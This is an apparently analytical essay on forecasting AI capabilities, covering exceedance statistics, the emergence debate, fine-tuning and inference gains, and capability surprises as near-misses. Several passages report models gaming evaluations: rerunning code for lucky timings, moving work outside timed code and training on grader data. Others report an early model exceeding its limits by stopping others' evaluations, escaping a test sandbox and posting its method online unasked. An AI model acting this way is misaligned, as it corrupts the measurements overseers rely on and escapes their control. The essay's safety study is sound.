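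By the time Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the measure already existed and the trend could work more like a real forecast. If Mythos Preview had been the start of an acceleration, with each model helping to build the next one faster, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. It was above by about the same amount. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing at the old pace from a higher starting point. It held to that conclusion after Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though it called the picture after Opus 5 "not conclusive".

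That caution seems right. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is nearly 11 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate. A model could be well ahead of the shifted trend or well behind it and still fall within the interval.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributed Mythos Preview's above-trend score to its larger size, since Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line. The post added that Anthropic had probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay. Opus 5 later became the first Opus model above the trend, which complicates the size explanation.

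### Exceedances that are only noise

AECI produces one number per model, so each model has only one opportunity to exceed a forecast. If a lab forecasts every benchmark separately, a model has many more opportunities to exceed a forecast by chance.

Suppose a lab makes 95% prediction intervals for 40 benchmarks and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Each result has a 2.5% chance of landing above its interval. If the results are independent, the expected number of exceedances is 40 × 0.025, which is 1, and the chance of at least one is

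$$1 - 0.975^{40} \approx 0.64$$

Even a flawless forecaster would have at least one exceedance to report for nearly two models in three. Two or more would occur for 26% of models, and four or more for less than 2%, so a lab can learn more from how many exceedances a model has than from whether it has any.

Benchmark results are rarely independent, however. A model that does better than expected on one coding test will probably do better on others. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of exceedances, which is still 1, but it makes them cluster. If all 40 results move together, there is a 2.5% chance that every one exceeds its interval and a 97.5% chance that none does. If the forecast errors follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 29%, and models with any will average three or four. A lab that assumed independence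 would take four exceedances as strong evidence that its forecasts were too low, but if the tests are correlated, a single chance error shared by all four could explain them.

The lab can reduce false alarms by widening its forecast intervals. Cutting each upper tail from 2.5% to 0.0625% keeps the chance of any false alarm across 40 benchmarks at or below 2.5%, however the results are correlated. But a result must then be about 3.2 standard deviations above the forecast to count as a surprise, instead of about 2, so the lab will miss some genuine surprises. Alternatively, the lab could choose in advance a few forecasts that matter most for safety and give the rest less weight.

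Repeated testing has the same effect. For its biological and chemical tests, Anthropic ran several versions of Mythos Preview from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model. But if a lab forecasts the score of one version and then tests five, the chance that the best score lands above the forecast interval rises from 2.5% to as much as 12%. A lab that reports the highest score should therefore forecast the highest score.

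Mythos Preview once did something similar when asked to make some code run faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its notes was about 7.58.

### False surprises

An exceedance can also be much too large to be chance and still reveal nothing about the model's abilities. This can happen through contamination, when questions or answers from the test were in the model's training data. The model can then remember an answer that the forecasters assumed it would have to work out. Anthropic examined this possibility for Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, including the SWE-bench series of real software problems. A lab can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the exceedance disappears.

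A model can also game the scoring. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, models have to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the work there, leaving almost nothing to time. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these evaluations before. It excluded the affected runs from the scores, and people checked the highest-scoring runs by hand. Without those checks, the lab would have mistaken a new skill at exploiting flaws in tests for a leap in research skill.

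Changes to the test setup are harder to notice. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that its language-model training task had been running on whatever type of processor happened to be available, which affected the measured speed-ups. In June 2026 it reran the task for ten models on one fixed setup. For the eight models with earlier published results, the scores changed by between −0.5% and +59%. Mythos Preview's speed-up went from 42.42 times to 60.81 times. (The April system card had given 51.91, so there are now three figures for one model on one task.)

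Mythos 5 scored 69.61 on the fixed setup, which is 64% higher than Mythos Preview's earlier result of 42.42 and 14% higher than the rerun. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the earlier numbers would have been badly surprised, mostly because of the processors.

Errors in older models' scores can have the same effect. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 to see whether the bug had lowered the model's scores, because underestimating one model makes the next one's improvement look larger than it is.

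### Results below the forecast

A model can also score below its developer's forecast. These shortfalls get less attention because they don't leave a lab with safeguards that are too weak, as long as the low score is accurate.

On the fixed version of the training task, Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of 32.64 times, well below the 50.67 of the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the records of its attempts and found that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and treated the result as good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The model seemed to have the ability, and pushing it harder might have brought it out.

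A surprising score can also come from faulty grading. In a test of whether models can get dangerous genetic sequences past a DNA supplier's screening, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven out of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview scored low mainly because the grading script wrongly penalised the reasonable approach it had chosen. Anthropic did not rely on this test for its decisions, but if it had, it could have taken the script's error as reassuring evidence that its strongest model lacked this ability.

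A lucky score for an older model can also produce a shortfall. Suppose a lab tests models by having them choose the better of two research proposals, and the best of several models agrees with experts on 60 of 100 pairs. The lab forecasts that its next model will do at least as well, but that model agrees with experts on only 50, which is no better than guessing.

The lab may have little reason to be surprised. With 100 pairs, guessing has a standard error of 5 points, so the original 60% was only two standard errors above chance. It was also the best of several results, which makes it more likely that luck played a part. The older model may never have been as good as its score suggested. In that case the newer model isn't worse, and the lab based its forecast on a score inflated by luck.

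### Skills that nobody forecast

These measures all require a forecast. If the developer did not forecast a capability, there is no interval to exceed, no error to standardise and no probability to put into the surprisal formula.

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli researcher who studied the intelligence failure before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, distinguished two kinds of surprise. A situational surprise is an event that a person did not expect at that moment but that fits their general picture of the world. A fundamental surprise shows that the picture is wrong.

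The hacking score of 75% is a situational surprise. The lab knew that models could hack and had a test for it, but guessed too low. It can correct the forecast and keep its method. Suppose instead that a tester reading the transcripts notices that the model can identify who wrote anonymous online posts from their writing style. Nobody at the lab had considered this skill, so the lab has no test, threshold or safeguard for it. Raising next year's hacking forecast won't help, and the lab has to ask which other skills are missing from its list.

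The same result can look like either kind. If Mythos Preview's 5.8 points were a one-time step, as Anthropic believes, the straight line was a good model of progress with one unusual result. If they had been the start of an acceleration, the straight-line assumption would have been wrong, along with every forecast based on it. In April nobody could tell which it was, and Anthropic didn't have much evidence either way until several models later.

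A lab can't predict a specific skill it hasn't thought of, but it can predict how often testers will find such skills. Its log might include the entry "20% chance that testers find at least one serious skill for which we have no forecast." The lab could score this like any other yes-or-no forecast if it decided beforehand what counts as serious.

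## How models come to exceed forecasts: training, fine-tuning and inference compute

A model can exceed its forecast during training, after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, or when someone gives it more computing time to answer. Only the first of these has to happen inside the lab. A customer with clever software can cause the others a year after release, and other people may know about it before the lab does.

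### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that training can produce surprises. It collects dozens of examples of emergence, in which a skill that smaller models lack appears in a larger one. On three-digit addition and subtraction, for instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher.

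Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the design changes they had suggested. A forecast that larger models of the same kind would also fail, based on GPT-3's result, would have been wrong.

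In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{full credit}) = p^L$$

The same formula applies to a task with L steps in which any mistake is fatal. For a task with 20 steps it gives these results:

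| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a 20-step problem, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 85% adds less than three percentage points to the chance of getting every step right, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 24. A small test makes the improvement look even more abrupt. On a test of 50 such problems, a model that gets 80% of steps right has a 56% chance of solving none of them. A lab could easily measure 0% for that model and 36% for the next, which gets 95% of steps right, and conclude that the skill had appeared suddenly.

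Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump became a smooth improvement when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

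Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this explained only part of the evidence. Many of their examples were multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long chain of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. On several of these tests, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities.

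*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second score is twice as good, though neither model's answers depend on the questions.

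The three sceptics later worked with a larger group on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which found limits to their own remedy. The paper follows individual test questions from the raw probability of the right answer to the final score. On one multiple-choice benchmark, that probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when only the listed answer options were taken into account, and switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation.

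A curve can therefore look smooth in hindsight and still be hard to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method also affected the trends. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved steadily in one study and erratically in another that used fewer answer options, among other differences.

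The mirage argument is also less reassuring for a safety team than it sounds. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may have achieved nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure danger. Even if the model's underlying skill improved gradually, the chance of a successful attack rose from 1% to 36%.

### Jumps that the arithmetic explains

The arithmetic works best when a task has many steps and researchers can score each one. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply. The researchers set aside the five best models, fitted a trend to the others' scores at each step, and used it to predict how the best five would do. The predictions were accurate at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one. In one group of problems,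 the last step was a simple division, a skill not limited to the largest models. The researchers attribute the failed prediction to mistakes the weaker models had already made in earlier steps.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network may be a similar case. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% success rate would require about 96% accuracy per step. A model with 90% accuracy per step would complete the attack only 3.4% of the time and would have about a 70% chance of failing all ten runs. An earlier model that failed every run could therefore have been only six percentage points less accurate on each step.

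Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If H is the number of steps it can manage with a success rate of s, then

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that length doubles to about 138 steps. A forecaster who underestimated per-step accuracy by that half a percentage point would therefore underestimate the achievable task length by a factor of two.

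The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption held up well in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, which gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word, yet even the best model tested without written-out reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns. Part of the reason was that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Letting them reason before answering fixed this, but making them larger did not. Reasoning also let models handle far more steps at once. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. So a forecast based on p and L can be too high for one model and far too low for another, depending on how they work through the task.

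### Jumps that it does not explain

Multiplying the probabilities of success on each step shows how small gains compound, but it can't explain why a model becomes able to do a step at all. The evidence for real jumps in that ability has become stronger since 2023.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing. The probability of landing in the good cluster rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained one model per size would have seen a sudden leap at the first size that succeeded. The two clusters remained when the researchers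 replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have created them.

Training a large model 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated independent training runs. They took a language model with 500 million parameters, randomly reset some of its final layers, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the copies learned the format. Resetting layers is only a substitute for independent training runs, and the models are tiny by current standards.

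If something similar happens in the largest models, a lab needs to forecast the probability of each cluster. It trains its biggest model only once, so it will see a score from just one of them. A single range in the middle would cover scores that almost no model gets. Instead, the lab could write, "30% chance that the model learns this skill, in which case it will score 60–80%; otherwise it will score below 5%." A score of 70% would then be fairly unlikely, but the forecast would have allowed for it.

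*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during a training run. The study used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model during training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size learned it at quite different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

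When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when predicting the next one. Copying the patterns of up to 16 components from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the new skill.

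Although repeating a sequence is much simpler than breaking into a computer, the experiment suggests that the timing of tests matters. A lab that tests only the finished model can't tell whether a skill appeared last week or two months ago, and a testing schedule based on a smaller model could start too late for a larger one.

### Fine-tuning and tools

When pretraining ends, a lab may have an accurate forecast of the base model's score, but people then start to improve the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this work raises performance. They reviewed published methods such as fine-tuning on better data, teaching a model to use a web browser, and generating many answers and picking the best.

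Compute-equivalent gain puts improvements on different tests on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50%, and a calculator raises its score to 60%. If the developer would have needed a model trained with 5C to reach 60% without the calculator, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Most of the surveyed methods improved performance on at least one benchmark as much as using over 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using over 20 times. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Most methods needed less than 1% of the original training compute as a one-off, though some made the model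 use up to 200 times as much compute to run.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains can also be very narrow. InstructGPT, an early version of the training that makes chatbots follow instructions, improved instruction following as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 would, but it brought no gain on many language benchmarks. A lab therefore can't predict all of a model's new scores by multiplying its training compute by a single number.

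Still, the estimates show how a forecast for a base model can become outdated. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding score takes training compute as its input and doesn't account for tools such as a calculator. In the invented example given earlier, the forecast pass rate was about 32%. If fine-tuning then improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the same formula gives 40%. The original forecast may have been exactly right for the base model, but people now use the fine-tuned one.

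Testing a method on a small model won't always predict its effect on a large one, because some methods work only on large models. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A lab that tried these methods on a small model would have left them out of its forecast for the large one.

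The biggest change since Davidson's review has been reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training at roughly 10 on several mathematics and science benchmarks, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the extra training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used. It found almost no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and said it was hard to predict how much reasoning would help on any particular one.

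Epoch AI expected the largest gains in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But it also pointed to OpenAI's 2025 work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. OpenAI had developed techniques for improving models on tasks that are hard to check and tried to make those techniques general. A forecaster who had assumed that reasoning training would stay limited to problems with checkable answers would have had to redo the forecast.

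Labs may be able to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning after it has begun. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes this formula:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the model's reward at the start and R_C its reward after training with compute C. A is the ceiling that the reward approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Curves fitted to the early part of a training run closely matched its final result. But different training methods had different ceilings, and some methods that led at low compute fell behind at high compute. A lab can use the formula only after choosing a method and training with it for a while, and the lab must still work out what a given reward means for a skill such as hacking.

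Researchers have also begun to forecast the results of pretraining and reinforcement learning together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that closely matched the best results measured in models with 50 to 680 million parameters. As the models grew, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%. A lab that kept the old share in its forecast would therefore be assuming an increasingly inefficient split of compute.

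### More computing time per answer

Part of the improvement Epoch AI measured came from reasoning models writing much more before they answer, rather than from training. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tried to separate the effects of training and extra writing. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and measured how far below the line 3.5 fell. This gap is the part of the improvement that extra writing can't explain.

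On a set of difficult school competition problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 34 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Toby Ord attributes 6 of those points to training and the other 28, or 82%, to reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. By his estimate, longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science benchmark and 92% on a harder mathematics test. Epoch AI had estimated a roughly even split, but it assumed that 3.7 with extended reasoning turned off wrote no more than 3.5, when it wrote about twice as much. Ord's correction is convincing for this pair of models, if 3.5 really was the base for 3.7. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

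A model therefore has a different score for each amount of computing time, so forecasters have to specify the amount they assume. For example, OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When Axios asked about the rise in hacking skill, OpenAI's Fouad Matin said that the "forcing function" was the model's ability to work for extended periods.

A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking attempts produce long logs that fill it up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the first that OpenAI trained to continue from one window to the next, through a process called compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in hacking tests and named this ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement.

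The system card's capture-the-flag score also counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. This turns a low success rate into a high score, the opposite of the effect of a long chain of steps. If all challenges were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 76% would require a success rate of about 11% per attempt, and a score of 27% would require just under 3%. Real challenges vary a lot in difficulty, so these figures are rough illustrations. But an attacker who gets one try faces much worse odds than the score suggests.

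Irregular, a security company that tested the same model for OpenAI, did not make full use of compaction and found no jump. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of its 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular also used different challenges, so compaction may not fully explain the contrast. METR tried compaction on its tasks, which focus less on hacking, and saw no significant benefit. It judged the model's abilities to be in line with expectations.

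Within the same few weeks, a reader could have concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was nearly three times as good as GPT-5 at hacking challenges, slightly worse than GPT-5, or about as good as expected overall. If the lab had logged only "we expect a moderate improvement in cyber skills", that forecast would have been right or wrong depending on which test the lab looked at.

Even for a single test, labs have to choose which setup to forecast. Forecasting only the standard setup lets them compare models fairly over time, but they may miss what a determined user could get out of the model. If they forecast the best setup anyone can find, they also have to predict how ingenious their own testers will be. Making a separate forecast for each setup would avoid confusing the two.

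### When to test again

During training, a lab can test checkpoints as it saves them. For skills with many steps, it should record the accuracy of each step as well as the number of completed tasks. A model with 90% accuracy per step will complete a 20-step attack only 12% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 95% will about triple that rate. A lab that sees per-step accuracy rising halfway through training still has time to strengthen its safeguards. Simpler related tests can also give early warning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which early results on such tests predicted later results on harder ones, though emergent abilities remained harder to predict than others.

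A lab gets less warning of skills that appear between two checkpoints, so it has to keep checkpoints close together. It could run a quick automatic test on every checkpoint and call in experts only when the score jumps, but this would catch only skills for which it already has a test.

After pretraining, a lab should retest whenever it changes the model or its tools, even if the change uses very little compute. A rule that required new tests only after a 10% increase in training compute, for example, would have missed Toolformer, whose fine-tuning added 0.1%. The lab also can't test improvements that other people will invent after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for these with a safety buffer, in which stronger protections start below the level the lab considers dangerous. If the example lab thinks 60% on its hacking test is dangerous and expects outside improvements to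 add up to 15 points, it should strengthen protections at 45%. It should also log the 15-point estimate as a forecast.

A lab can do much of its forecasting for inference compute before release by testing the model with several budgets. Suppose the model scores 50% on the hacking test with the usual budget, and each tenfold increase has so far added 10 points. Users who spend ten times as much would probably reach 60%. The lab should run the test at that budget if it can, and test again when new software lets the model work for longer than the lab has tried. It should also retest after a large fall in the price of computing, because many more people can then afford the bigger budget even though the model hasn't changed.

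## Whether a capability surprise is a near-miss

However often a lab tests, a model can have a skill for some time before anyone measures it. In the running example, the lab's staff may have used the model for a month before the hacking test gave a score of 75%. The argument for calling this a near-miss has four steps:

1. A near-miss is an event in which chance or a remaining barrier prevented harm.
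2. Developers choose safeguards for the capability they have forecast.
3. A model that exceeds its forecast has therefore spent some time under safeguards chosen for a weaker one.
4. If no harm followed, chance or another barrier must have prevented it.

Together these steps imply that every result above the forecast is a near-miss. But suppose the lab finds that its model also plays chess far better than anyone predicted. The lab chose its safeguards for a weak chess player, its staff used a strong one for a month, and nobody was hurt. Calling that a near-miss would be absurd, so at least one step must be wrong or incomplete.

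### Was there a path to harm?

The mistake in the chess example is to infer that something prevented harm from the fact that no harm followed. No harm followed because the chess skill wasn't going to cause any.

To call a surprise a near-miss, a lab has to describe how the extra skill could have caused harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI notes that the second risk exists during internal development as well as after release, so keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove it.

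For either path, the chance of harm over some period is roughly

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{skill suffices}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Take some invented numbers for the month of internal use. There is a 2% chance that an employee, an intruder or the model itself attempts something harmful. A model as good as the lab expected would have had enough skill to succeed 5% of the time, but the real one has enough 50% of the time. The safeguards miss 20% of the attempts that would otherwise work. The lab thought it was running a risk of 1 in 5,000, and the real risk was 1 in 500.

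For the chess skill, the middle term is zero. If the lab ran its hacking test on an isolated machine before anyone else used the model, the first term is close to zero, and the 75% score is little more than a forecasting error.

Whether 1 in 500 is "near" depends on what could have happened. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's definition of near misses as events with "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" that by chance do not. Most people would probably consider a risk of 1 in 500 trivial if the worst outcome is a few leaked files, but not if it is a regional blackout.

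This definition covers only harm avoided by chance, while the one in the argument also includes harm that a remaining barrier prevented. Under the narrower definition, a theft stopped by an access control isn't a near-miss, because the control worked. The wider definition seems more useful to a lab, which often can't tell whether a control worked because it was strong or because the attempt was weak.

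The people who decide whether a path existed are the same people who just misjudged the model. If they didn't foresee the skill, they may not foresee its uses either. A lab can reduce this problem by having them write down which paths they ruled out and why, so that someone else can check. The lab can't eliminate the problem, and for a very unfamiliar skill, failing to think of a path is weak evidence that there is none.

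### Did the lab choose its safeguards for a weaker model?

Developers do choose safeguards based on what they expect, but mostly before they have test results. Until the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its most advanced models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor all training and other use in which a model had tools. The company began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools only after its August 7 warning about that model.

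By release, however, a lab has usually tested the model and can choose safeguards for the capability it measured. If the tests are good, a surprise may delay the release, but the public never gets the model with the wrong safeguards. The argument is therefore strongest for surprises during training and internal use, or gains that outsiders find after release, and weakest for skills that the lab discovers in time to add safeguards.

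Safeguards can also have a margin. The lab that expected 40% but prepared for 80% had adequate protection when the model scored 75%. Engineers build in margins because they know their estimates will sometimes be wrong. It would be strange to report an error within the margin as a near-miss, just as nobody reports one when a bridge carries a heavier lorry than usual but is still within its limit.

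One reply to this is that the result used up 35 of the 40 points of margin, so a slightly larger error would have exceeded it. Another is that some margins are accidental. Suppose the lab had prepared for a score of 40%, but its safeguards happened to be strong enough for 80% because a large customer had insisted on strict access controls. The model would have been equally safe, but the lab would have been lucky. Only a planned margin shows that the lab's process allowed for forecasting errors, and a lab can prove it planned the margin only if it wrote it down beforehand.

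### A condition or an event?

Another objection is that a near-miss is an event, while an unexpected skill is a condition. Like the worn valve from the beginning, the 75% model behind weak monitoring makes an accident more likely, but nothing may happen for months. On this view, the surprise is a precursor, or what many safety managers would call an unsafe condition.

This objection mostly succeeds. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview helps show why, because the company recorded both a condition and a series of events. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. It later wrote that when it first deployed these early versions internally, it had not known how much risk they posed. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour were poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the problems appeared.

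In one case, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation. It stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it published internal technical material on a public web page, which the user had not wanted. Both actions did some harm, if only to Anthropic, so "incident" fits them better than "near-miss".

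A third case is closer to a near-miss, because events had begun to move towards something serious and a remaining barrier limited them. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, gaining broad internet access on the way, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Then, without being asked, the model posted details of its method on several public websites. The restricted computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and the model showed no ability to reach the weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

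A poor forecast of skill explains at most part of this. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing tasks and says later training greatly reduced the problem. Anthropic could have predicted the model's hacking score perfectly and still not foreseen that the model would post its methods online. But if it had expected such strong skills, it might have given the early versions less access.

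A lab in this position should record the gap between the model's skill and its safeguards as a precursor that began when the model acquired the skill and ended when the safeguards caught up. It should record anything that went wrong during that time as a separate event, with its own date and causes.

### When good news is also a warning

The simplest objection to treating a capability surprise as a safety event is that the surprise is good news. Labs spend enormous sums trying to make their models more capable, and a model's hacking skill can help people find and fix security flaws before criminals use them.

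A capability surprise can be welcome and still be a near-miss. A test pilot whose aircraft climbs much faster than its designers calculated will be pleased with the engine, but should also want to know what else they miscalculated. Experiments also suggest that people are bad at noticing danger in events that turned out well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Ratings for near-misses and successes were similar, and both differed significantly from ratings for failures. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations lose an opportunity to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near-misses.

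Their next set of studies examined what people do after learning about near-misses. In one study, described in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, two groups saw the same data about failures, but only one also read a final paragraph about near-misses. Across the studies, near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

Feeling a little safer after a near-miss could be reasonable, since it is some evidence that a system can cope, but the evidence is usually weak. Suppose a lab thinks that surprises of a certain kind have either a 2% or a 20% chance of causing harm, and considers the two equally likely. Its average estimate is 11%. After one harmless surprise, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) lowers that to about 10%. After five in a row, the estimate is still almost 7%. Dillon and Tinsley considered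 whether their participants were making this kind of calculation, and concluded that people's sense of danger had fallen, but not necessarily their estimate of the probability of failure.

Later research found similar effects elsewhere. According to PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, pilots judged close calls much as they judged safe flights. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, whose abstract Schneier reproduces, studied hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. They found that people took more risks after a near-miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

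So the description an organisation chooses can affect what its staff do next. Its leaders matter too. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research which found that NASA was better at recognising near-misses when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of its projects.

The experiments by Dillon and Tinsley support the claim that a lab's satisfaction with a result is poor evidence that the result was safe. They don't show that a capability surprise is a near-miss, because the researchers had already decided which events were near-misses, and a lab has to work that out for itself. AI developers may be even more tempted than NASA to treat a near-miss as a success, since a surprising score gives them a better product than they expected, while a near-miss on a space mission gives NASA only the outcome it already wanted.

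### Two questions for sorting cases

The objections leave two independent questions about any result. The first is whether the developer forecast it. The second is whether it exceeded the safeguards in place, meaning that the model had a dangerous skill in a setting where nobody could rely on those safeguards to contain it.

| | Safeguards were enough | Safeguards were not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | A dangerous skill that the lab prepared for | A dangerous skill that the lab expected but did not prepare for |
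| **Not forecast** | An unexpected skill at chess | A hacking score of 75% under safeguards for 40% |

OpenAI's work on biology comes close to the first case. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. High capability in biology is far more dangerous than skill at chess, but OpenAI expected its models to reach the threshold, so reaching it would not have been a surprise. Nor would it have been a near-miss if the new protections were good enough. Conversely, a result isn't a safety matter just because it was a surprise.

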